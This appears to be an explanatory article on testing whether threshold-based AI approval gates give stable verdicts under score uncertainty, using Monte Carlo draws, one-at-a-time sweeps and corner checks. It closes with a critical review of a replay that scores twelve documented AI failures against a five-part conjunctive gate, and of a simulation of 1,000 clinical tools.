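# Monte Carlo and perturbation tests of threshold-based AI approval decisions

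## How a threshold verdict is tested

Organisations often base part of the decision to put an AI system into use on fixed score thresholds. Reviewers score the system for qualities such as safety, bias and calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right), and a rule compares the scores with the thresholds to produce a verdict such as approve or reject. The scores are estimates, and a different test set or reviewer would have produced slightly different ones. Monte Carlo tests and perturbation tests examine whether such differences would change the verdict, by rerunning the rule on altered scores and counting how often the verdict changes. The methods come from measurement science and mathematical modelling, and official guidelines for assessing the impact of public policy already prescribe similar analyses.

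Such a test shows whether a verdict is stable, not whether it is right. For example, a hospital might measure a system's safety on patients quite unlike its own and get a score so far above the threshold that every altered version of the score still leads to approval. The approval could still be a mistake, because the system may be less safe for the hospital's own patients.

### Gates and their uncertain inputs

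A gate is a rule that turns scores into a verdict by comparing them with thresholds. Each scored input is a feature, and the distance between its score and its threshold is the margin. Gates combine features in two main ways. A conjunctive gate approves only if every feature meets its own threshold, or floor. Other gates compare a single threshold with a composite score, which is a weighted average of the features. Only the composite score lets a high score on one feature offset a low score on another. Some gates also have a third verdict, refer for review, for scores close to a threshold.

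Take an invented system with three features.

| Feature | Score | Floor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Bias (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Calibration | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

This system passes a conjunctive gate because all three scores meet their minimums. It also passes an equal-weight composite test with a threshold of 0.60, because its average score is 0.757.

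How far a score of 0.75 can be trusted depends on how it was produced. If it is the share of test cases that the system handled safely, and testers ran 72 cases, sampling error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.85. With 1,000 cases, the interval would extend less than 0.03 either side. More cases do not remove the uncertainty from rater judgement. Two careful readers scoring the same file against a rubric may give it 0.70 and 0.80. Sometimes there is no evidence and the analyst has to assume a value, as happened with 28.3% of the inputs in *When documented AI failures meet a frozen non-compensatory gate set* (2026), which replayed past failures through a gate.

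Uncertainty about the choice of model is harder to specify. A calibration score depends on the formula used to compute it from raw results, and another reasonable formula might give a different score. An analyst can vary the formula along with the other inputs. If the formula stays fixed, varying the other inputs will not reveal its effect. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about every assumption left outside the set of varied inputs.

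The usual way to express this uncertainty is an uncertainty band, the range within which a feature's true value is thought to lie. In the example, each band extends 0.10 either side of the score, so the band for safety runs from 0.65 to 0.85. A flip is a change of verdict caused by a change of input, and a decision is fragile if its verdict flips under variation that reviewers judge plausible. Whether a decision counts as fragile therefore depends largely on the band that someone chooses.

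### The Monte Carlo test

A Monte Carlo test draws all the uncertain inputs at random many times and records the verdict each time. The standard procedure, which can be adapted to a gate, appears in *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) for people who calibrate weights and instruments.

1. Run the gate on the original scores and note the verdict.
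2. Give each feature a band and a shape, meaning a statement of how likely each value in the band is. If features depend on one another, describe them jointly.
3. Choose the number of draws, M.
4. Draw a value for every feature at once, run the gate on that set of values, and record the verdict. Do this M times.
5. Count the draws whose verdict differs from the original one, and divide by M.

The result is the flip rate. Write x₀ for the original scores, xᵣ for the scores in draw r, and g for the gate. Then

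flip rate = (1/M) × Σ 1[g(xᵣ) ≠ g(x₀)], summed over r = 1, …, M,

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The guide uses the same counting device to estimate the probability that a measured quantity falls below some value. Most of its other machinery, such as averages and intervals for the output, suits continuous quantities like mass or voltage and has little use when the output is a verdict.

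The example can be solved exactly by hand. Suppose each feature is drawn independently and uniformly from its band. Bias never falls below 0.62 and calibration never below 0.70, so both always clear their floors of 0.60. Safety clears 0.70 only in the upper 0.15 of its 0.20-wide band, which happens in 75% of draws. The conjunctive gate therefore approves in 75% of draws and has a flip rate of 25%. The composite never flips, because even with all three features at the bottom of their bands, the average is 0.657, still above 0.60.

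A feature with margin m and a uniform band of half-width w meets its floor with probability (w + m)/2w, or with certainty if m is at least w. For independent features, the chance that a conjunctive gate approves is the product of these probabilities. Uncertainty therefore affects approvals and rejections unequally. Suppose a gate has ten features, each with a margin of 0.08 and a half-width of 0.10. Every feature passes on its original score, and each taken alone passes in 90% of draws. But all ten pass together in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of draws, so the original approval flips more often than it holds. A reviewer who inspected the features one by one would probably still call the approval safe.

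Using a finite number of draws, M, adds sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of M. If the true flip rate is 25%, an estimate from 200 draws will typically be within about 6 percentage points of it, and one from 10,000 draws within about 1 point. Extra draws take little compute when the gate is a few comparisons, but they become expensive if each one requires running the AI system again.

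### The perturbation sweep

A perturbation sweep changes the scores in fixed steps instead of at random. The analyst starts from the original scores, moves one feature up and down by a chosen step while holding the others fixed, and runs the gate at each value. The analyst notes where the verdict changes, then resets the feature and repeats the process with the next one. Sweeps can also move several features together, but moving one at a time is far more common.

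In the example, a sweep in steps of 0.01, up to 0.10 either side, shows that safety can fall by 0.05, to 0.70, without changing the verdict, but the conjunctive gate rejects at 0.69. No change in bias or calibration within that range flips the verdict. The reviewer now knows which feature to measure better and how much room there is, and can explain the finding in a sentence.

The sweep also produces a flip rate, but it is a poor one to quote. Five of its 60 stops (three features, 20 steps each) produce a rejection, a rate of 8.3%, while the Monte Carlo test on the same gate with the same bands gives 25%. The two rates measure different things, because two thirds of the sweep's stops vary features that cannot change the verdict here, whereas every random draw varies safety. Widening the sweep to include features with large margins would lower its flip rate further without making the verdict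 more secure.

Saltelli and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis, which measures how uncertain an output is, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs responsible for that uncertainty. A Monte Carlo flip rate is a form of uncertainty analysis, and a sweep is a crude attempt at sensitivity analysis. A Monte Carlo test can serve both purposes if the analyst keeps the draws and records which floor failed in each rejected one. In the example, the safety floor would be the one that failed every time.

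### What no flips in 200 draws can establish

If a Monte Carlo test makes 200 draws and none of them flips the verdict, the verdict may still have a small probability of flipping. A gate with a true flip probability of 1% would give no flips in 200 draws about 13% of the time, since 0.99²⁰⁰ is 0.134. The useful figure to report is the highest flip probability compatible with the result.

To find it, let p be the probability that one draw flips the verdict. The chance that 200 independent draws all leave it unchanged is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has sunk to 5%:

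(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149.

If the verdict flips in none of 200 draws, the flip probability is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. This follows from what medical statisticians call the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at about 3/n after n trials without an event. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who might assume that a complication they had not yet seen could not happen. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, note that the rule assumes independent trials and that the exact bound is easy to compute. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 draws.

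*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism of the rule compounds when analysts combine probabilities, and a small calculation supports this. Suppose a reviewer tests ten verdicts with 200 separate draws each and finds no flips. The bound for each verdict is 1.5%, so adding the ten bounds would allow the flip probabilities to total 15%. But if the total were 15%, the chance of seeing no flips in 2,000 draws would be less than one in a trillion. Applying the same formula to all the draws at once bounds the total at about 1.5%.

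The bound also applies only to the bands the analyst chose. If a band is too narrow, even ten thousand draws with no change in the verdict show only that the verdict is stable within that band.

### Checking two corners

Sampling is unnecessary for the many gates in which raising a feature can never turn an approval into a rejection, such as conjunctive gates and composites whose weights are all positive. Two runs are enough for these gates, one with every feature at the bottom of its band and one with every feature at the top. If the gate approves at the bottom, it approves everywhere in the band, because every other point has equal or higher feature values. If it rejects at the top, it rejects everywhere. If it rejects at the bottom and approves at the top, the decision is not stable across the band.

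In the example, the scores at the all-low corner are 0.65, 0.62 and 0.70. Safety misses its floor, so the conjunctive gate rejects. The gate approves at the all-high corner of 0.85, 0.82 and 0.90, so its verdict can flip. The composite scores 0.657 at the all-low corner and approves, which proves that its verdict cannot flip anywhere in the band. Two evaluations are enough to establish with certainty whether a verdict can flip, however many features there are, while 200 draws could only bound the chance of a flip.

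The corner test can be severe because it gives no probability. If the bands in the example are widened to 0.16 either side, the all-low corner of the composite scores 0.597, just under the threshold, and the corner test reports that a flip is possible. But the verdict flips only in a small region next to that corner, where independent uniform draws would land about once in 200,000. A Monte Carlo test with 200 draws would almost certainly find no flips. Both results are correct, but a reviewer who wants a guarantee will care about the possible flip, while one who wants to know the likely consequences of measurement error can reasonably ignore it.

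The argument fails if a higher score can turn approval into rejection. For example, a gate might require a screening tool to refer between 5% and 15% of patients, since too few referrals would suggest missed disease and too many would overwhelm the clinic. Raising the referral rate from 14% to 16% would then cause a rejection. An analyst can often fix this by scoring the feature differently, for instance as distance from the middle of the permitted range. Otherwise, checking the corners doesn't establish the verdict in the interior, and the analyst needs sampling or a fuller search.

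### What one-at-a-time sweeps miss

If the example is changed so that bias and calibration both score 0.59, against the same floors of 0.60, and safety stays at 0.75, the conjunctive gate rejects. Raising both failing scores by 0.01 turns the rejection into an approval, but a one-at-a-time sweep never tests that combination. When the sweep raises bias, even to 1.00, the gate still rejects because calibration is at 0.59, and raising calibration alone fails for the same reason. The sweep therefore finds no flips, which can make the rejection look solid.

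A Monte Carlo test of the same system reveals the weakness. When each feature's score is drawn independently and uniformly from within 0.10 of its original value, bias reaches its floor in 45% of draws, calibration in 45% and safety in 75%. The gate therefore approves the system in about 15% of draws (0.45 × 0.45 × 0.75). The corner test also reveals it, because all three features clear their floors at the all-high corner.

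A conjunctive gate approves only if every feature meets its floor, so only its rejections can require several scores to change before the verdict flips. If an approval becomes a rejection anywhere in the band, some feature is below its floor at that point, and moving that feature alone would also flip the verdict. A one-at-a-time sweep is therefore a complete check on an approval, provided it reaches the ends of the bands in fine enough steps. It can never find a flip for a rejection with two or more failed floors. A report that all the rejections survived such a sweep is therefore not very informative unless it also gives the number of floors each one missed.

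With composites, the difficulty can affect approvals as well. In the original example, the composite is 0.757, and lowering one feature by 0.20 reduces it by only a third of that, to 0.69, so no single step of 0.20 flips the verdict. Lowering all three features by 0.20 reduces the score to 0.557, which is a rejection.

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, gave an argument against one-at-a-time designs that does not depend on any particular model. If every input is rescaled so that its band has length 1, the possible combinations of three inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and the original scores sit at its centre. Moving one input to the end of its band covers a distance of ½, from the centre to the middle of a face. Every point that the design can reach therefore lies on or inside the sphere that just fits in the cube, and the design never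 tests combinations outside that sphere, including those at the corners.

In three dimensions the sphere fills about half of the cube. The share then falls very quickly as inputs are added. For k inputs it is

π^(k/2) / (Γ(k/2 + 1) × 2ᵏ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For k = 10 this comes to π⁵/(120 × 1,024), or 0.0025. One-at-a-time moves with ten inputs thus leave over 99.75% of the space unexplored. Even that is kind to the method, because the moves do not fill the sphere. They run along a cross of ten lines through its centre. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), which repeats the calculation for its own purposes, calls the ratio a very generous upper bound.

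The numbers describe where a design can reach, not whether the verdict changes elsewhere. Two hundred random points have no volume either, but they can fall anywhere. For a conjunctive approval with ten features, the unexplored 99.75% contains no surprises, as the argument about single floors showed. Saltelli and colleagues make an exception for models known to be linear. A composite score is linear, so an analyst who records the score at each step can add up the separate effects and calculate which joint changes would cross the threshold. An analyst who records only verdicts cannot do this, because the verdict changes abruptly at the threshold rather than linearly. The geometric argument seems to me strongest for gates whose structure nobody has examined, or whose features feed into one another through an intermediate model.

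One-at-a-time designs nevertheless remain common. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 subject areas and judged that 42% failed to explore the input space properly. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016), an earlier plain-language article, gave an apparent failure rate of 96 in 100 for 2014, so the estimate depends heavily on which papers one counts. The review's 2017 preprint, *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues), offers several explanations. Two are innocent: when only one input has moved, any change in the output must come from that input, and modellers trust their starting point and prefer to stay near it. A less innocent explanation is that moving all the inputs together may produce an inconveniently wide spread of results.

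### Width, shape and correlation

The flip rate depends on the band as much as on the gate. The table gives exact flip rates for the original example at four half-widths, with uniform bands. "Independent" means the three features vary separately. "Together" means they all rise or fall by the same amount in each draw.

| Half-width of band | Conjunctive, independent | Conjunctive, together | Composite, independent | Composite, together |
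|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 40% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 37.5% | 0.6% | 10.8% |

The width of the band is the crudest influence on the result. At 0.05 the conjunctive approval holds in every run, and at 0.20 it holds in about half, although the system and its scores are the same in both rows. An analyst can therefore get a particular answer by choosing the band. Saltelli and colleagues recognise this risk in the preprint, where they ask auditors of policy models to check whether someone has inflated or deflated the input uncertainties. The defence is to derive the band before running the test, for example from the number of test cases or the measured disagreement between raters. Under OIML's guide, a distribution can be based on expert judgement or repeated measurement, but the reason for the choice should be recorded.

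The shape of the assumed distribution can change the results substantially even when its endpoints are fixed, though methods sections often give it no more than half a line. If safety ranges from 0.65 to 0.85, a uniform distribution puts it below 0.70 in 25% of draws. A triangular distribution that peaks at the original score of 0.75 lowers this to 12.5%, because values near the peak are more likely. The guide also describes a U-shaped distribution, which makes values near the endpoints more likely and raises the figure to 33%. A normal distribution with 95% of its weight inside the band gives about 16%. Because its tails extend outside the band, bias, which could never fail under the uniform assumption, fails in nearly 1% of draws, and the flip rate for the whole gate is about 17%.

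Correlation between errors in different features is easier to overlook. One unrepresentative test set can inflate the scores for both safety and calibration, and a generous rater tends to be generous on every feature. With shared errors, the conjunctive gate in the table flips less often, because every draw in which bias fails is now one in which safety also fails. The composite flips more often, from 0.6% to 10.8% at the widest band, because errors no longer cancel in the average. Assuming independence therefore overstates how often the gate's approval flips and greatly understates how often the composite's does. For the rejected system with two features at 0.59, shared errors raise the proportion of draws that end in approval from 15% to 45%.

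Errors can also run in opposite directions. For example, a developer might tune a system in a way that improves safety but worsens bias. If the two features move in exactly opposite directions in the widest band, the conjunctive gate flips in 57.5% of draws, more than under independence. The corner test is then less conclusive, because the corner where both features are low may not be possible. An approval that passes at that corner is still stable, but one that fails there may be stable too.

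OIML handles dependent inputs by giving them a joint distribution or by rewriting them in terms of more basic quantities that are independent. For a gate, the second approach might mean drawing one value for the difficulty of the test set and letting it shift both safety and calibration, with a separate small error for each. Analysts often lack the data to estimate how strongly the features are correlated, but they can at least run the test once with independent errors and once with fully shared errors, and report both flip rates.

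## Twelve past AI failures run through a five-part gate

In *When documented AI failures meet a frozen non-compensatory gate set*, Walter C. Brown took twelve AI failures from 2014 to 2021, scored each system from public documents, and ran the scores through a conjunctive gate to see whether it would have kept the system out of use. "Frozen" means that the gate's rules stayed the same throughout this exercise. Brown then used random draws, a stepped sweep and several related tests to change the scores, or the gate itself, and see whether the verdicts held.

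The study's sole author, Brown, has a commercial interest in the result. According to Ethical Alpha Audit's *Platform Launch*, Brown founded the firm and audits health AI with a proprietary method that emphasises thresholds whose failures cannot be offset. The study does not directly validate that service, because the five components in Ethical Alpha Audit's *Methodology* include deployment monitoring but not calibration, which the replay tests. The replay's public summary, dated April 2026, lists forty claims and the file behind each, but no threshold values or band widths. The omission is awkward because in Ethical Alpha Audit's *Beyond undocumented thresholds* (2026), Brown criticises clinical AI for relying on "magic numbers", thresholds with no written justification. A quality check on 12 April 2026 reran the code and reproduced the stored outputs, which confirms the arithmetic but does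 not show whether the scores were right.

### From case files to verdicts

The twelve failures come from seven sectors and are a convenience sample, chosen because they are well documented. They include Epic's model for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), Babylon's symptom checker, an Optum algorithm for selecting patients for extra care, and Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The sample also includes Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, the algorithm used for UK A-level grades in 2020, an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, and the face-analysis products examined in the Gender Shades study.

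Each of the 12 cases is scored on 15 features, which gives 180 values. Each value is scored using a rubric and labelled by source. The reported percentages work out to 49 values taken directly from documents, 68 derived by applying rules to documented facts, 51 based on assumption, and 12 labelled "uncertain". The average confidence per value is 0.591.

The 15 features feed a gate with five parts: safety, bias, calibration, traceability (how well a reviewer can trace the system's data and decisions) and evidence (how much of it there is). Each part, which Brown also calls a gate, has its own floor, and a system must pass all five. Ethical Alpha Audit's *From governance principles to conjunctive deployment rules* (2026) sets out the design. In that design, the floors depend on how risky the system is, and staff may override the bias, calibration and traceability parts under stated conditions,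 but never safety or evidence. Brown describes the paper's default values as provisional. The replay uses four threshold profiles, and its main results come from the moderate profile.

Under the moderate profile, the gate rejects 11 of the 12 failures. It approves the Google retinopathy system, which passes the safety threshold by 0.05. This system is a different product from the autonomous eye-screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in 2018. The gate also approves all 12 FDA-cleared devices that Brown added as controls.

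### Removing parts of the gate

To check whether any rejection depended on one badly chosen floor, Brown removed each part in turn and reran the gate. No rejection became an approval. Removing two parts at once turned six rejections into approvals. Optum, Gender Shades and the A-level algorithm pass without the safety and bias parts, Google Flu and Uber pass without the safety and calibration parts, and Babylon passes without the evidence and traceability parts.

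For a conjunctive gate, this test amounts to counting the parts each case failed. Removing one part rescues a rejected case only if it failed no other part, and removing a pair rescues it only if it passed everything outside the pair. The six rescued cases therefore failed exactly two parts each, and the other five rejected cases failed at least three. The table shows that the failure counts in the summary agree. The table's last two columns follow from the pairs just listed.

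| Part of the gate | Cases failing it | Of the six rescued by removing a pair | Of the other five rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Bias | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Calibration | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Traceability | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Evidence | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 12 | 17 |

Babylon is the only rejected case that passes safety. Everything else the gate stops, it would stop on safety alone.

Brown interprets the result as defence in depth, meaning that the parts back one another up. This is true of the gate's logic, since a mistake in one floor would not have let any of the 11 systems through. But two parts are separate safeguards only if they fail for separate reasons, and the study declares 20 overlaps in which features depend on one another. Suppose one feature, such as the quality of outside validation, feeds both safety and evidence. If a scorer wrongly marks it low, both parts may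 fail. If both do, removing either part would leave the rejection in place, but correcting that one score would overturn it. The removal test cannot detect this because it does not change the scores.

### Why the sweep cannot move most rejections

In the sweep, features move by up to 0.20 in either direction. All 11 rejections hold, and only the retinopathy approval flips.

Most of this result already followed from the removal test. Each rejected case fails at least two parts of the gate, and the sweep appears to change one feature at a time, so it can reverse a rejection only if that feature affects every part the case fails. If each feature affects only one part, changing a single feature cannot reverse any rejection, even across the entire scale.

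So "robust" here may describe very different rejections. One system might miss its two floors by 0.02 and 0.03, and raising both scores by 0.03 would get it approved. Another might miss them by 0.30 and 0.40. The sweep gives the same result for both. A more useful test would raise all the failed parts together and record the smallest increase that produces an approval. The public summary gives the margin only for the retinopathy case, so readers cannot calculate that increase for the other 11.

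The sweep suits the retinopathy case much better, because lowering any one part below its floor is enough to overturn an approval. Brown's manuscript reports eight flip points across four features, but the log files record seven, and the summary marks the figure as only partially verified. The same case flips either way, but the count is hard to interpret. If raising a feature can never hurt, the verdict changes only once as that feature moves along its range, so four features should give four flip points. The count of eight probably includes every step at which the gate rejects, in which case a finer step size would have produced a larger number from the same system.

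### What "outcome-stable" can mean

The Monte Carlo test draws values from a low-to-high band for each score, 200 times per case. Brown reports that all 12 cases are "outcome-stable" under the moderate profile, including the retinopathy case that flips in the sweep. The summary does not define "outcome-stable," and the strength of the result depends on the definition.

It may mean that no draw changed the verdict. In that case the bands must be narrow. Suppose the safety score is a single number drawn uniformly from a band of half-width w. With a margin of 0.05, and w larger than that, the chance that a draw falls below the floor is

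(w − 0.05)/2w.

Keeping this below 1.5%, the upper bound implied by no flips in 200 draws, requires a half-width of at most about 0.0515, barely wider than the margin. If the safety score were the average of two features with independent errors, each feature's band could extend about 0.06 either side. The sweep moved features by up to 0.20, so it could easily flip an approval that none of the draws flipped.

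The two results would then be compatible, but the bands would be hard to justify. More than a third of the 180 values are assumed or uncertain, and half-widths of 0.05 or 0.06 imply that these values are known quite precisely. The bands might also be lopsided. If the safety band extends less than 0.05 below the score, no draw can fail on safety, however far the band extends above it. Either way, someone would need to explain why the true value could not be lower.

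"Outcome-stable" could instead have a much weaker meaning, that the most common verdict across the draws matches the original one. Under the same assumptions, the retinopathy approval flips in 25% of draws with a half-width of 0.10 and in 37.5% with 0.20, yet both would count as stable. The flip rate, (w − 0.05)/2w, stays below one half however large the half-width w. More generally, when only one score is uncertain and its band is symmetrical, an approval always counts as stable under this standard, no matter how wide the band.

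Publishing the bands and the number of changed verdicts for each case would settle the question. Brown fixed the random seed, so others can reproduce the same 200 draws, but this does not provide the bands or the counts.

The 11 rejections also look secure in the Monte Carlo draws, because the rejected cases failed multiple parts of the gate, and all the failed parts would have to pass in the same draw to reverse a rejection. That happens more often if the parts share errors, which would make the rejections less secure. The 20 declared overlaps make some shared error plausible, and the public summary doesn't indicate that the draws allow for it.

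### A smaller change to three kinds of score

Another test changes the calibration, bias and traceability values by 0.05 and runs the 12 cases under all four threshold profiles. Of the 48 resulting verdicts, 46 stay the same. The other two, for Epic and Babylon, change under the permissive profile.

The moderate result offers little reassurance because the test does not vary the safety or evidence scores, and every rejected case fails at least one of those two parts. Ten fail safety, and Babylon fails evidence. Unless the altered values also feed into safety or evidence, changing them could not have reversed any of the 11 rejections, whether by 0.05 or by 0.50. The retinopathy approval was the only moderate verdict that could have flipped, and the test did not vary its safety score, where the margin is known to be small.

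The permissive flips are more informative because they show that, with looser thresholds, the verdicts on Epic and Babylon depend on a difference of 0.05 in at least one score. That is a small difference for a data set with so many assumed values. Reporting only the overall rate of 46 in 48, or 96%, would hide that both flips are among the 12 verdicts of a single profile.

### Two composite scores near the threshold

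Brown also applied a composite rule with a threshold of 0.50 to the same evidence. The composite gives the same result as the gate in ten cases and differs only on Google Flu, which scores 0.5675, and Uber, which scores 0.5125, approving both. Like the gate, it must therefore approve the retinopathy system. It stops nine of the 12 failures, against 11 for the gate.

Both disagreements illustrate the argument for conjunctive rules. Google Flu and Uber each fail safety and calibration, but higher scores on other criteria lift their averages above the composite's threshold. The size of the gate's advantage depends on that threshold. At 0.52, the composite would reject Uber, and at 0.57 it would reject both, leaving the gate with no advantage on the 12 failures. The higher threshold might also wrongly reject some of the 12 control devices, but the summary does not give their composite scores.

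The composite approves Uber by a margin of only 0.0125. If its five domains have equal weight, a fall of 0.0625 in one domain is enough to reverse that approval, while reversing Google Flu's would take a fall of 0.3375. Lowering bias, calibration and traceability by 0.05 each would reduce an equally weighted composite by 0.03, more than twice Uber's margin. Brown acknowledges that the composite's decision on Uber can flip. The comparison supports the claim that averaging can conceal a failed part, but two cases, one of them so close to the threshold, are too few to estimate how often that happens.

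### Hindsight in the scores

The replay is supposed to show what the gate would have decided before deployment, but 60 of the 64 documents used for the scores date from after the incidents. Only four date from before deployment. Someone reading an investigation into a failed system already knows that it failed, and may know facts that nobody could have known when the system went into use.

Epic's sepsis model shows how much this could matter. Such models are commonly measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Lessons Learned from Misaligned Algorithms* (Halamka and Cerrato, 2022) says Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. University of Michigan investigators later tested it on more than 27,600 patients and found an AUC of 0.63. According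 to Mayo Clinic Platform, the model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, 67% of those who had it.

Suppose a gate requires an AUC of at least 0.70, an invented figure, and an analyst tests scores within 0.05 of the assigned value. If the analyst starts from the Michigan result, every draw falls between 0.58 and 0.68, and the gate always rejects. If the analyst starts from the bottom of Epic's range, every draw falls between 0.71 and 0.81, and the gate always approves. Each verdict is stable, so adding noise around either value would not reveal that the outcome depends on the date of the document used.

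The sweep and the draws in the replay share a limitation because both start from the values the scorer assigned. *Sensitivity auditing*, by Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, takes a broader approach, extending sensitivity analysis into a checklist for auditing models that inform decisions. A similar audit of the replay would need to examine how the scorer arrived at those values, starting with the dates of the documents.

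An investigation published after a failure may establish something that was already true and discoverable beforehand, so relying on it does not always involve hindsight. For example, a careful buyer could have found out at the time that nobody outside the company had tested a system, and a gate could reasonably give the system a lower score for that. The hindsight objection is stronger for safety, where later evidence of harm can easily influence the score. This matters because 10 of the 11 rejected cases fail on safety, while only three fail on evidence, which is probably the easiest part to judge before deployment.

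Hindsight can also affect the assumed values. For 51 of the 180 scores, the documents gave no answer, so someone had to supply one knowing that the system had failed. A rubric limits that choice, but the person applying it still knows the outcome. Freezing the gate prevents an analyst from adjusting the thresholds until the failures are rejected, but the scores can still be revised. In eight failures that Brown calls "core-equivalent", a later layer of evidence upgraded 16 features and replaced eight assumed values.

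A fairer replay would give scorers only pre-deployment documents, remove system names, and mix failures with controls so that scorers would not know which cases were supposed to fail. The present collection could not support such a study because its four early documents cannot cover 12 cases unless some deal with several systems.

The University of Melbourne's *Deployed worldwide. Validated nowhere* also argues that better checks would have caught the problems with Epic's model. It proposes a prospective silent trial, in which a hospital runs the model on its own patients without letting the output affect their care. This claim is also made in hindsight, but a silent trial would have produced new performance data before deployment, whereas the replay assumes that reviewers would have assigned roughly the scores that the later documents support.

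### Perfect separation in 91 cases

Brown extended the replay to 91 cases (61 failures and 30 controls), and the moderate gate classified all of them correctly. Brown warns against treating this result as a forecast of how the gate would perform on new systems, because the perfect separation follows from how the cases were encoded and from the gate's conjunctive logic.

The figures for the 49 failures in the second tier of the set support that caution. Their average confidence is about 0.383, well below the 0.591 of the original 12, and they fail an average of 4.0 parts each, compared with 2.6 for the original rejected cases. All 49 fail safety. The gate thus rejects systems most decisively where the evidence is weakest. That may be sensible, because a buyer has good reason to refuse a poorly documented system, but the score alone does not show whether a rejection reflects missing information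 or a known defect. The 30 controls are all FDA-authorised devices, so the set has few difficult cases in between, such as a well-documented system with one moderate weakness.

Subtracting the 49 second-tier failures and 30 controls from the total of 91 leaves 12 cases. If these are the original 12 failures, the gate should still approve the retinopathy system and so cannot have caught every failure. Either the 12 are different cases or the retinopathy system received different scores. A separate exported results file covers 20 failures and 12 controls and also shows no errors. Brown documents this mismatch with the original result of 11 out of 12 and says that combining figures from the different layers would make them invalid.

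### One thousand simulated clinical tools

Real cases give no independent measure of whether the scores were right, so Brown also built a simulation in which the truth is known. In Ethical Alpha Audit's *How often do "reasonable" scoring rules approve unsafe clinical AI?* (2026), the program creates 1,000 imaginary clinical tools and gives each a hidden state, safe or unsafe. High-risk tools make up 30% of the total, and each has a 35% chance of being unsafe. The rest each have a 15% chance, so on average about 210 of the 1,000 tools are unsafe. Each tool receives noisy scores in the five domains, and the rules use only these scores, not the hidden state.

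The conjunctive gate uses thresholds that depend on the tool's risk and allows limited overrides. The three alternatives are a composite calibrated to approve the same share of tools as the gate, a looser "moderate" composite that approves about 2.2 times as many, and a majority rule that approves any tool passing at least three of the five parts.

| Rule | Tools approved | Unsafe tools approved, as a share of all tools |
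|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive gate | about 28.5% | 0% |
| Matched composite | same as the gate | above zero; no figure given |
| Moderate composite | about 63% | about 0.9% |
| Majority rule | no figure given | about 2.2% |

The gate approves no unsafe tools, but it also rejects about 505 of the roughly 790 safe ones. The moderate composite approves about nine unsafe tools, but also around 330 more safe ones than the gate. Which is better depends on how much harm an unsafe tool does and how much good a safe one does, and the simulation includes neither. Comparing the gate with the matched composite would be fairer, because both approve the same number of tools. The summary states that the matched composite still approves some unsafe tools but omits the rate, so the size of the gate's advantage at equal strictness remains unclear.

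The estimate of zero also needs an upper bound. Brown bootstraps the confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the simulated tools and recalculating the rates. If the sample contains no unsafe approvals, every resample will also contain none, and the interval will be zero to zero. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit of about 0.3% of all tools, or about 1% of those approved. The moderate composite's rate among approved tools is about 1.4%, so the true gap may be narrower than the difference between the point estimates.

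Brown then varies the thresholds from 60% to 140% of their default values, in 17 steps, and the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.20, in 15 steps. This resembles a perturbation sweep, but it counts unsafe approvals at each setting instead of changed verdicts. The two counts can be very different. If extra noise causes 20 safe tools to lose approval and 20 other safe tools to gain it, 40 verdicts change while the number of unsafe approvals stays the same. A rule that approves every tool would approve all 210 unsafe ones without any verdict ever changing.

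The gate has an advantage over an average score when unsafe tools are weaker on some parts than others, as they are in the main model, because it requires a tool to pass every part. For example, a tool scoring 0.30 on safety and 0.80 on the other four parts has an average of 0.70. A composite with a threshold of 0.60 approves it, while a gate with floors of 0.60 rejects it. If an unsafe tool scores 0.55 on every part, both rules reject it.

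Brown tests three other failure patterns. When unsafe tools fail uniformly, the gate's lead over the moderate composite shrinks towards its lead over a matched composite, which suggests that much of the lead came from approving fewer tools. When failures are random or only partly uneven, the gate approves some unsafe tools, though fewer than the moderate composite does. The zero in the main model therefore depends on its assumptions about failure as well as on the gate. The summary doesn't give exact rates for these three patterns. Brown calls the parameters illustrative and notes that they do not come from any particular health system.

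The simulation also includes a tool modelled on Epic's, which fails all five domains. In the replay, however, a change of 0.05 is enough to flip the Epic verdict under the permissive profile. The two exercises may use different scores or thresholds, so the results don't contradict each other, but they show how much a failure's apparent severity can depend on how someone encodes it.

A further study in the programme takes a more thorough approach to sensitivity. Ethical Alpha Audit's *Research programme* (2026) outlines a preregistered Monte Carlo model that looks for the best available trade-offs between detection, throughput, harm and friction, and uses Sobol indices to identify the most influential inputs. The outline includes no results. A first-order Sobol index measures how much of the variance in an output Y comes from one input Xᵢ acting alone:

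Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

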